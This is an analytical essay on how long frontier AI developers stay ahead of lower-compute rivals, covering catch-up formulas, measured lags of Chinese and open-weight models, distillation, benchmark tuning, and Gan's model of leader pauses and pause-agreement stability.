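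Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long tasks when planning and knowledge are not an obstacle. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, but even the best of this group, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

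The formula is too simple, and it can overstate or understate how long a task a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, so accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Using a bigger model didn't fix this, but reasoning before answering did. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's V3 couldn't complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. A follower can therefore complete longer tasks by using a different kind of training and more inference, without matching the leader's pre-training. Real agents can also notice an error and go back, which the formula rules out.

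### Gaps that close and gaps that don't

Fogelson and colleagues now accept that the original conclusion depends on the measure. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between leader and follower shrinks to zero in the long run, however much faster the leader's compute grows, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute rises is meek. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a technical condition on how smoothly it grows). Hardly anything grows that slowly, and even the logarithm of the logarithm of compute leaves a permanent gap, which is 0.66 with the MIT growth rates.

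Capability on the Epoch index is roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, so the index counts as mighty. On this index, the follower falls further behind by the same number of points every year. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the capability gap grows or shrinks, but it doesn't affect the lag in months.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's measurements of the task length at which models succeed half the time. In their example, leader and follower start level with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the leader's task length doubles every seven months. By March 2033, the leader's model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 14,000 hours, and the follower's on tasks of 67 hours. But on a task that takes a person one hour, the follower by then succeeds 97% of the time and the leader almost always. The gap on that task peaks at about 34 percentage points in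 the autumn of 2026 and is under 3 points by 2033. The researchers describe the curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and task lengths have recently doubled much faster than every seven months.

The right measure depends on what people want from the model. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so anyone who just wants to beat humans doesn't need a supercomputer. But in a match between two chess programs, the one with more compute may keep its advantage. Similarly, a programmer who checks an agent's work every few hours will eventually notice little difference between the leader's model and the follower's, but one who wants to hand over a whole project will keep paying for the leader's.

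The same distinction determines whether high spending protects a leader's business. If customers need only a fixed standard, a huge training run gives the leader a temporary advantage. If they always want longer tasks done, or if a contract goes to whichever model is best by any margin, the advantage can last as long as the leader keeps outspending everyone else. Lynch described scale to Murray as "a short-term strategy", which fits customers with a fixed standard better than those who always want more.

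### Do small developers get the same improvements?

The follower in the MIT model spends nothing on research and still gets 2.8-fold better algorithms every year. Later work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests this rate is too high, because the biggest improvements they found help large training runs much more than small ones. Interpolating between their totals for different sizes of run gives a developer with 10^20 operations a gain of about 1.8-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. If the follower improves at that rate and the leader at the original rate, the gap in loss peaks later, after 3.9 years, and the peak is about 50% larger. The lag grows by 7.8 months a year instead of 5.8.

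Ho and others had looked for this effect in the 2024 study that produced the 2.8 figure. They let the scaling exponents change over time and found that the changes contributed almost nothing. Whichever study is right, the gap in loss still closes eventually. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a bias towards large runs has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending, which their results already allow for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless to a developer without the compute to exploit them, but even then the follower would still gain from cheaper chips.

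Secrecy could slow the follower too. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by training compute and score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They separated the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, and each developer's own methods. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first part of the period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year, so 2.8 is a plausible figure for shared progress. But some developers also used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small ones did, and a follower without their methods or data lacks that advantage.

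Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first part of the period and 88% in the last, while the compute used for the best model rose almost 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to large amounts of compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier. Yet the minimum compute a major developer needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years.

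They found that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and this estimate can be used to check the convergence in benchmark scores. Suppose the two developers in the MIT model both start at 50%. After two years the leader scores 86% and the follower 72%. After ten years both score over 99%, but the follower makes about 80 times as many mistakes. In a thousand answers, the follower's model would get about nine wrong and the leader's probably none. That difference matters to someone who relies on all thousand being right, though someone who checks every answer might never notice it.

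## Testing the bound on labs with a tenth of the compute

The follower's budget stays at $1,000 in the MIT model, but real rivals increase their spending. Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models are the obvious test of the basic bound. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

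Epoch AI asked whether labs with a tenth of the leader's compute can compensate by using it more efficiently. Only efficiency gains that the leader doesn't share can make up the difference.

### Three routes to efficiency

A poorer developer can try to invent better methods than the leader, but if invention favours anyone, it is probably the leader. It takes compute to test whether an idea still works in a large run, and richer companies can pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scaling laws and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of compute. Developers with less compute do invent things too. DeepSeek devised a more compact way for a model to store the text it is working on, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute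 may even help a company invent, because one with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

Copying is easier. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, knowing only the outline of its design. The copy used about half as much compute but scored 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, so it is weak evidence that copying saves compute. Leaders also copy their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a firm's own market value by only 2% to 3%. That effect is hard to convert into compute, but it doesn't look large enough to offset a tenfold shortage.

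The basic bound already assumes that followers copy every method immediately and for free, so copying can explain why a follower matches the bound, but not why a follower would beat it.

Distillation helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of R1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, against R1's 71.5%, and 94% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for such scores several-fold on GPQA-Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The large difference in compute savings between the two benchmarks suggests that much of the gain is narrow.

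Evidence on broader abilities suggests a smaller saving. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred the full model's answers only 56% of the time. But OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Neither case measures training compute directly, and Epoch AI treats them as weak evidence for a several-fold saving.

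The saving also has limits. The smallest distilled Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% on GPQA-Diamond. A follower that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI concludes that poorer developers can narrow a tenfold gap several times over but probably can't close it, though another breakthrough like reasoning models could change that. It expects the gap between American and Chinese developers to narrow little in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips in China. But a follower can be only a few months behind even if it never closes the capability gap.

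### How many months behind

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and found the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one index point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

For open-weight models from January to May 2026, Epoch AI used a looser test. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag on that test was four months. It would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the average at three months.

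The lag on hacking tasks is similar or slightly longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AISI used its own tests and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, although AISI treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of them.

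The shortest recent lag comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which used an index from Artificial Analysis to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. No better open model came out in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. The 64-day lag is the better figure to compare with the bound, although someone who relied on open models on 3 December was 93 days behind.

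The estimated lag can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was only about two months behind.

### The bound in reverse

When both budgets grow at the same rate, the longest possible lead is ln R / (ln r + ln g). If a follower catches up as soon as it can afford to, we can put in a measured lag and solve for the combined rate at which the follower gains on a fixed target:

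r × g = R^(1/L),

with L in years. For a tenfold ratio and a lag of seven months, r × g is 10^(12/7), or about 52. For four months it is 10^3, or 1,000.

| Measured lag | Length | r × g at a tenfold ratio | r if g is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests | 8 months | 32 | 6 |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 52 | 10 |
| Open models in early 2026, strict test | 6 months | 100 | 20 |
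| Open models in early 2026, loose test | 4 months | 1,000 | 200 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 8,400 | 1,700 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, developer's own figures | 2 months | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

The last column uses the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute. Company spending implies a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Since a dollar also buys 49% more computing each year, the number of operations that spending buys grows about 6-fold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI.

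With g at 5, the average Chinese lag of seven months implies that r is about 10, which is Epoch AI's best guess. A lag of six months implies an r of 20, Scher's central estimate for MIRI. But a lag of four months implies 200, the top of Scher's interval, and the two shortest lags imply rates that nobody has proposed. If r is instead the older rate of 3, r × g is only 15 and the bound is ten months, so even the Chinese average is three months too short to be explained by money alone.

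If the lag is shorter than the bound, either the follower had help that the formula leaves out or one of the numbers is wrong. A longer lag also needs explaining. At r = 60 the bound is just under five months, so the average Chinese developer would have been two months later than its budget required.

Short lags are a very poor way to measure r. Reducing the lag from seven months to six doubles the implied r × g, and reducing it from four to three multiplies it by ten. The bound is more useful for predicting lags, since any r from 10 to 200 gives a lead of between four and seven months.

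It also isn't clear that followers' training runs have grown fivefold a year. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations in December 2024 and its V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 a year later, only about 1.3 times as many. Moonshot's runs nearly doubled between Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, a rate of a little over threefold a year. If the leader had ten times the follower's compute when it first reached a level, a seven-month lag implies an r of 40 at DeepSeek's rate of growth and 16 at Moonshot's, both within MIRI's range of 16 to 60.

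Training time makes the short lags harder to explain. Epoch AI notes that a follower that knew all the leader's methods on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them. With a four-month lag, that leaves one month for the cost to fall to the follower's level, which would require r × g to be a trillion, so followers evidently start training before the leader's release.

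### Which budget belongs in the formula

The ratio of ten may be too high, which could explain the short lags. The labs' final training runs may be closer in size than their total research budgets.

MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose what they spend on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which made it possible to check this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of the final runs behind each company's released models. Denain and Wu had already made the same estimate for OpenAI's 2024 spending. The dollar amounts in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

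| | Research compute in a year | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute in total, but only 15 times as much on final runs. For Zhipu, the ratios are 23 and 18. With r = 10 and g = 5, using the ratio for final runs instead of the total shortens the bound from 11 months to 8 for MiniMax and from 10 to 9 for Zhipu.

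The total compute budget is the right measure if a follower has to repeat the leader's experiments. If it can learn from the leader what works and go straight to training, only the final run matters. The disclosures fall between these two cases. Both companies put more than three quarters of their research compute into something other than final runs, so they can't be learning everything they need from the leader. But they may be testing ideas of their own, so matching an old OpenAI model may not require all those experiments.

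Scher and others estimated r from the compute in final runs, so r should be paired with the ratio of compute between labs' final runs. To use total compute budgets instead, we would need to know how fast the compute needed for a whole development project falls. That rate is probably different, because a follower can skip some experiments.

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits that, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. With only three companies and such wide error margins, we can't tell whether followers save on research.

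If OpenAI's total budget had been only ten times MiniMax's, their shares would imply final runs that differed by a factor of 4.2. A four-month lag would then imply an r × g of 77 instead of 1,000, leaving little to explain. But the actual ratios of total budgets are larger than ten. Even Anthropic's $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 was about 11 times Zhipu's and 22 times MiniMax's, if we scale Epoch AI's part-year figures for the two Chinese companies up to a full year.

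Estimates for individual models already put the ratio between final training runs at about ten. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 against 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, and 4 × 10^25 for o1 against 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's R1. The figures for the two OpenAI models are speculative, but they suggest that tenfold is about right for final runs and too low for total budgets. Research spending therefore explains little of the excess.

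### Distillation as a one-off saving

Distillation enters the formula in the same way as a wasteful first attempt by the leader. If it makes catching up k times cheaper, the lead shrinks by ln k / ln r with fixed budgets. With growing budgets, the lead becomes

L = ln(R/k) / (ln r + ln g).

At r = 3 and g = 5, a twofold saving cuts the ten-month bound for a tenfold ratio to seven months, and a fourfold saving cuts it to four. If r is 10, a saving of 2.7-fold is enough for four months. These are modest amounts compared with the several-fold saving that Epoch AI considers plausible, so distillation could account for the whole excess without any need for r to be 200. (A catch-up rate like Scher's already reflects whatever followers gained from stronger models. Anyone who uses it should not subtract the saving again.)

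A follower can distill each new model the leader releases, but it gets the saving only once at each level. This matters most for a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute, which would be 14 months behind with r = 3, g = 5 and a fourfold saving, but eight months behind with r = 200 and no separate saving. Both versions put a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute four months behind, so measured lags for developers with much less compute than that could tell us which version is right.

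Some distillation fairly clearly takes place, but it is unclear how much it contributes. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, and that analysts say this isn't the only explanation for their progress. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) collects Anthropic's allegations of at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which would help explain how a follower can respond so quickly.

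The companies' ranking doesn't match these numbers. Moonshot has had the best open model with about a quarter of MiniMax's exchanges. At the 10,000 tokens per exchange that Epoch AI assumes, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distill R1 into the Qwen models. This counts somewhat against distillation as the main cause. But the figures are one company's allegations, cover different periods, and leave out exchanges with other companies' models. For example, an analysis of the words that models overuse suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini.

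### Flattering scores and unreleased models

Much of the excess may come from the benchmarks. By DeepSeek's account, its V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them used non-public questions. On one, which involved rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. On the other, a partly secret set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46%, compared with 63%. On the public GPQA-Diamond, it scored 90%, compared with 91%.

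Tuning to public benchmarks would produce this pattern, although the non-public tests may cover skills that DeepSeek neglected. Either way, inverting the bound gives an r × g of a million with DeepSeek's figures and 32 with CAISI's. With g at 5, CAISI's eight months requires an r of only about 6, which is the top of the older range, so that evidence shows no excess.

Moonshot's results also vary between benchmarks, as DeepSeek's do. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out, it ranked third on Artificial Analysis' general index but first in a contest in building web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5. A buyer who wanted a model for building web pages would have concluded that Moonshot had no lag.

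The release date is also a poor measure of when a leader reached a capability. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Counting from the announcement adds nearly four months to the lag of every follower that matched o3, though OpenAI may have improved the model in between. If the leader holds a model back for h months and the follower releases its own at once, the true lead is the measured lag plus h. A three-month delay would turn a four-month lag into a seven-month lead and reduce the implied r × g from 1,000 to 52.

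Some models stay private for longer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, and Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A leader can also use a private model for its own research, and the measured lags don't reflect this. But followers hold models back too. Alibaba keeps its best ones closed, so comparing open and closed models doesn't show everything that Chinese developers can do.

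### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Private tests are the easiest way to check for tuning. If the lag is the same on questions that no developer has seen, tuning can't explain why it is short. The results so far differ between models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of a model released six months earlier, and hacking ability similar to that of one released four months earlier. These results are closer to the public benchmarks than DeepSeek's were, so tuning may explain a lot about DeepSeek's model but little about GLM-5.2.

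Distillation is harder to isolate, and SCSP accepts that benchmark data alone can't separate it from China's own engineering progress. A better test would use models that outsiders can't query. If followers depend on distillation, they should take unusually long to match abilities that only those models have. AISI says its lag of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models match Mythos Preview's gains within that time, distillation from that model can't be the reason.

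The news site The Decoder sees Kimi K3's weak results on hacking as support for the distillation allegations. That would make sense if Claude's safeguards kept hacking help out of the data Moonshot collected. But CAISI based its estimate of K3's hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, and GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, with a shorter lag on hacking than overall.

Amazon isn't short of money, but by Raschka's count its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. Amazon may have less freedom to train on a competitor's outputs, or it may have given the project a small part of its budget. If Amazon used more training compute than Moonshot, the spending ratio couldn't explain why Amazon was further behind.

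The missing evidence on budgets is in company accounts. Denain and Wu hope that stock market listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will provide it. The dates when leading labs finished training their models would show how much of the lead comes before release, but companies have little reason to publish them.

The explanations also lead to different predictions about what happens if the leader slows down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. They argue that today's lag matters less than how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. A follower with good methods of its own would keep its pace, but one that relied on distillation would slow down as it approached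 the leader, because it would run out of stronger models to learn from.

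## A model of how long a leader stays ahead after it stops

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower's dependence on the leader with equations. Gan asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The answer depends on how long a leader that has stopped stays ahead of a follower that hasn't.

### The follower's two sources of progress

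Gan puts capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI systems can do machine-learning engineering without people. At 1, they outperform human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower some distance G below it. In the simplest version of the model, the follower advances each month by

a + δG.

Here a is the progress the follower makes through its own research. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge the follower picks up from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If δ is 0.1, diffusion closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less progress as the follower catches up.

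Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. From then on only the follower moves, so the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. Solving that equation gives the gap after t months:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Diffusion alone would never finish the job, because a fixed share of a shrinking gap always leaves something over. The follower's own research closes the rest. Setting G(t) to zero gives the catch-up time:

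T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The number u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower is getting four times as much progress from the leader as from its own work.

We can compare this with the original lead. Before the halt, the follower was keeping pace with the leader, so both moved at a + δG₀ a month, and the lead was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

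T*/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

δ and G₀ have dropped out, and only u matters. With no diffusion the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. The ratio rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important. For a six-month lead, it gives these catch-up times:

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress before the halt | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
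| 25% | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

### How six months becomes twelve

For the main example, Gan takes two numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The follower is six months behind, the middle of the group's range, and would need twelve months to catch up with a halted leader. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is therefore 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion accounts for 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress before the halt, and closes about 13% of the gap each month.

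With those values, the follower's year looks like this:

| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's speed, compared with before the halt | Share of its progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The follower closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight for the second half. At its original speed, it would have caught up in six months. It slows down because it has less and less left to learn from the leader, until it advances only through its own research.

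The academic copy of AlphaFold 2 and the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 fit this pattern, since most of them fell short of the originals. But neither case shows how long the last part of catching up takes, and that part accounts for most of the extra six months.

Gan's full version is more complicated because the follower's own research also speeds up. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. Better models also speed up research, making it ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Refitting the model to the same six and twelve months gives a δ of 10.6% a month and a diffusion share of 81%, so the simple version is a good guide.

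### A leader that slows down

A leader can also keep going at a lower speed, ν. The gap then changes by ν − a − δG each month and moves towards the level at which these terms balance:

G* = (ν − a) / δ.

If the leader's reduced speed, ν, is at least as high as the speed of the follower's own research, a, the gap never reaches zero. If ν is lower, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first. The threshold is a because a follower that has drawn level gets nothing more from diffusion. In the example, a is a fifth of the leader's original speed, so a leader that slows down by 80% still isn't overtaken.

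But a narrow lead isn't much use to a leader that may want to stop later. If the leader drops to half speed, then on the simple version's numbers the capability gap shrinks by half in the first year and eventually settles at 37% of its original size. The time the leader could stop without losing the lead falls from 12 months to about 8 after a year, and eventually to just under 7.

Measured in months, though, the lead first grows from six to a little over seven, because the slower follower takes longer to reach the point where the leader slowed down. After a year it is back to six, and it then settles at about four and a half. A government that looked only at the lag between models during that first year would see no reason to worry, even though the time for which the leader could stop had already fallen by a third.

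In the full version of the model, the leader at full speed puts half its compute into capability research, but it needs to put in only 0.86% to stay ahead for good. If it puts 0.5% into capability research and 25% into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low partly because research speed depends on the square root of compute. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full pace, and the leader can match that with less than a fiftieth of its usual research compute.

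The AI Futures Project proposes a slowdown well above this threshold. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's simulations, a leader that does this could always halt for at least four and a half months without being overtaken. For a leader that continues at full speed, that minimum is almost ten months.

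The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late, when AI is more dangerous and more helpful to safety researchers. Gan simulates a rule like this, which caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and so slows the leader mainly near the top of the scale. Under this rule, the leader's margin falls to a month and a half at its lowest. Because the follower is still racing at that stage with powerful models of its own, this slowdown is the worst of these options for the lead, even though it is the best for the leader's own safety.

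### When both sides pause

If both countries stop, the capability gap stays the same, but the leader's safety margin shrinks because both countries keep building data centres. If the follower secretly resumes work a year later, it has four times as much compute, and its own research runs twice as fast. Doubling *a* in the simple formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts it to 5.1. The full model gives 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 after a two-year pause.

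The catch-up time falls more slowly than research speeds up, because followers still make much of their progress through diffusion, which doesn't depend on compute. Followers that rely more on their own research start with shorter catch-up times, and those times also shrink faster. In the next table, every follower is six months behind when the pause begins. The last column shows how long an agreement can hold in Gan's example.

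| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | After 1 year of pause | After 2 years | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% diffusion, own research at 13% of the leader's pace | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| 61% diffusion, own research at 27% | 9.1 months | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 41% diffusion, own research at 42% | 7.6 months | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | 3.3 | 1.7 | never |
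| No diffusion, same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 | 1.2 | never |

The follower in the last row catches up in less time than its lag. It has to repeat the leader's last six months of work, but it has about twice as much compute as the leader had at the same stage, so it works roughly 1.4 times as fast. A leader that stops while facing an equally well-equipped rival therefore stays ahead for less time than the length of its lead.

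This limits how long a pause agreement can last. If the follower cheats, the leader can respond in time only if inspectors find out before the follower has caught up. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more intensive and more expensive inspections. Each country will pay for them only while a monitored pause is better for it than a race. In Gan's example, the pause stops being better in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. If restarting takes two months, the limit is month 10.9. At half the inspection cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8, and at double the cost neither country would sign. The costs and national payoffs are illustrative, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. But the shrinking catch-up time is a problem for any long pause, including the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's own plan.

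Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes the same problem in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that if a deal broke down after several years, work that would have taken a year at the start might take a month. He proposes that each country should be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began, for instance through kill switches in the chips. In Gan's terms, that would set research speed back to where it was before the pause. But this only helps once someone has noticed the cheating. Until then, a secret project with access to the new chips can use them.

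A leader that is overtaken during a pause can also still win the race. Gan simulates a leader that waits 36 months while the follower races from the first day. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. When it restarts, it has 64 times as much compute as at the beginning, so it covers in under four months what would originally have taken 18, while the follower, once in front, has nobody to learn from. The limit of 18.9 months therefore assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to gain a military advantage. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

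### Where the lead and catch-up times come from

Gan chose δ and a so that the follower would start six months behind and need twelve months to catch up. The diffusion share of about 80% follows from that choice, so citing it as evidence for the twelve months would be circular.

The AI Futures Project puts the "raw capabilities lead" of the United States over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Its post gives these reasons but no calculation. The project wanted to show that the United States could slow down alone for a while without losing its lead, and it concludes that this could gain "at most a year or so".

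In the interview, Kokotajlo said that some of what China learns is public. Everyone could see that Anthropic had invested heavily in coding agents and that this was starting to work, so others did the same. Companies' secrets also leak, and he assumed that Chinese intelligence services had deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. He concluded that slowing American progress is the most effective way to slow Chinese progress. He was discussing a moderate slowdown, of perhaps 25% to 50%, and said that he hadn't thought it through in great detail. He expected China to catch up "only a little bit", which fits the half-speed example if he meant the lead in months, but not if he meant the capability gap.

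Other sources support the six-month lead fairly well, including Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models lag by seven months on average. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a joint assessment by the American and British governments that put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in hacking ability. But these figures compare today's models, and Gan's scale starts at a milestone that the AI Futures Project's staff expect between 2027 and 2030. The lead could be quite different by then.

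The catch-up time has no such support, since no leading country has ever stopped. Small changes in either input also have a large effect on the diffusion share:

| Lead | Catch-up time | Implied share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% |
| 6 months | 9 months | 58% |

If China would really need nine months instead of twelve, diffusion would account for little more than half of its progress.

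Direct evidence on the share is thin. The blog post *America First* says of the link between Chinese and American progress, "Mostly, I have a few interesting tweets." Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers are making genuine innovations. This is consistent with an 80% share, because diffusion also includes published research, leaks and imitation. *America First* also says that American companies have adopted several techniques that Chinese companies pioneered. In Gan's equation, knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower. If it also flows back, the leader would have fewer new techniques to adopt when the follower slowed down, and a leader that resumed work after a pause might be able to use methods the follower had developed in the meantime.

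### How strong is the follower's own research?

The calibration implies that a follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. By Gan's square-root rule, the leader would move at that pace with 1.7% of its compute. Real followers seem to have more than that. In 2025, Zhipu and MiniMax each had between 5% and 9% as much research compute as Anthropic, so by the same rule their own research should run at 21% to 30% of the leader's pace. In the table of followers, a follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace catches up in nine months, and an agreement holds for eight months.

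The square-root rule may overstate how fast followers move, though. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* implies that a developer with a tenth of the compute moves at about 17% of the full pace, with a range from 13% to 29%. At that pace, catching up would take around 11 months, so twelve months looks a little long but not unreasonable for such a follower.

A country might also pool its compute. *Why America Wins*, an earlier piece by the AI Futures Project, explained why the group expected China to be only three to six months behind although America had five times the compute. The gap depends on how much compute a single project has, and both countries divide theirs among many companies. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced AI compute, but in the group's scenario China gathers about 10% in one national effort. Under the square-root rule, ten times as much compute would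 make the follower's own research 3.2 times as fast. If China pooled its compute just as the leader halted, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of six months instead of twelve.

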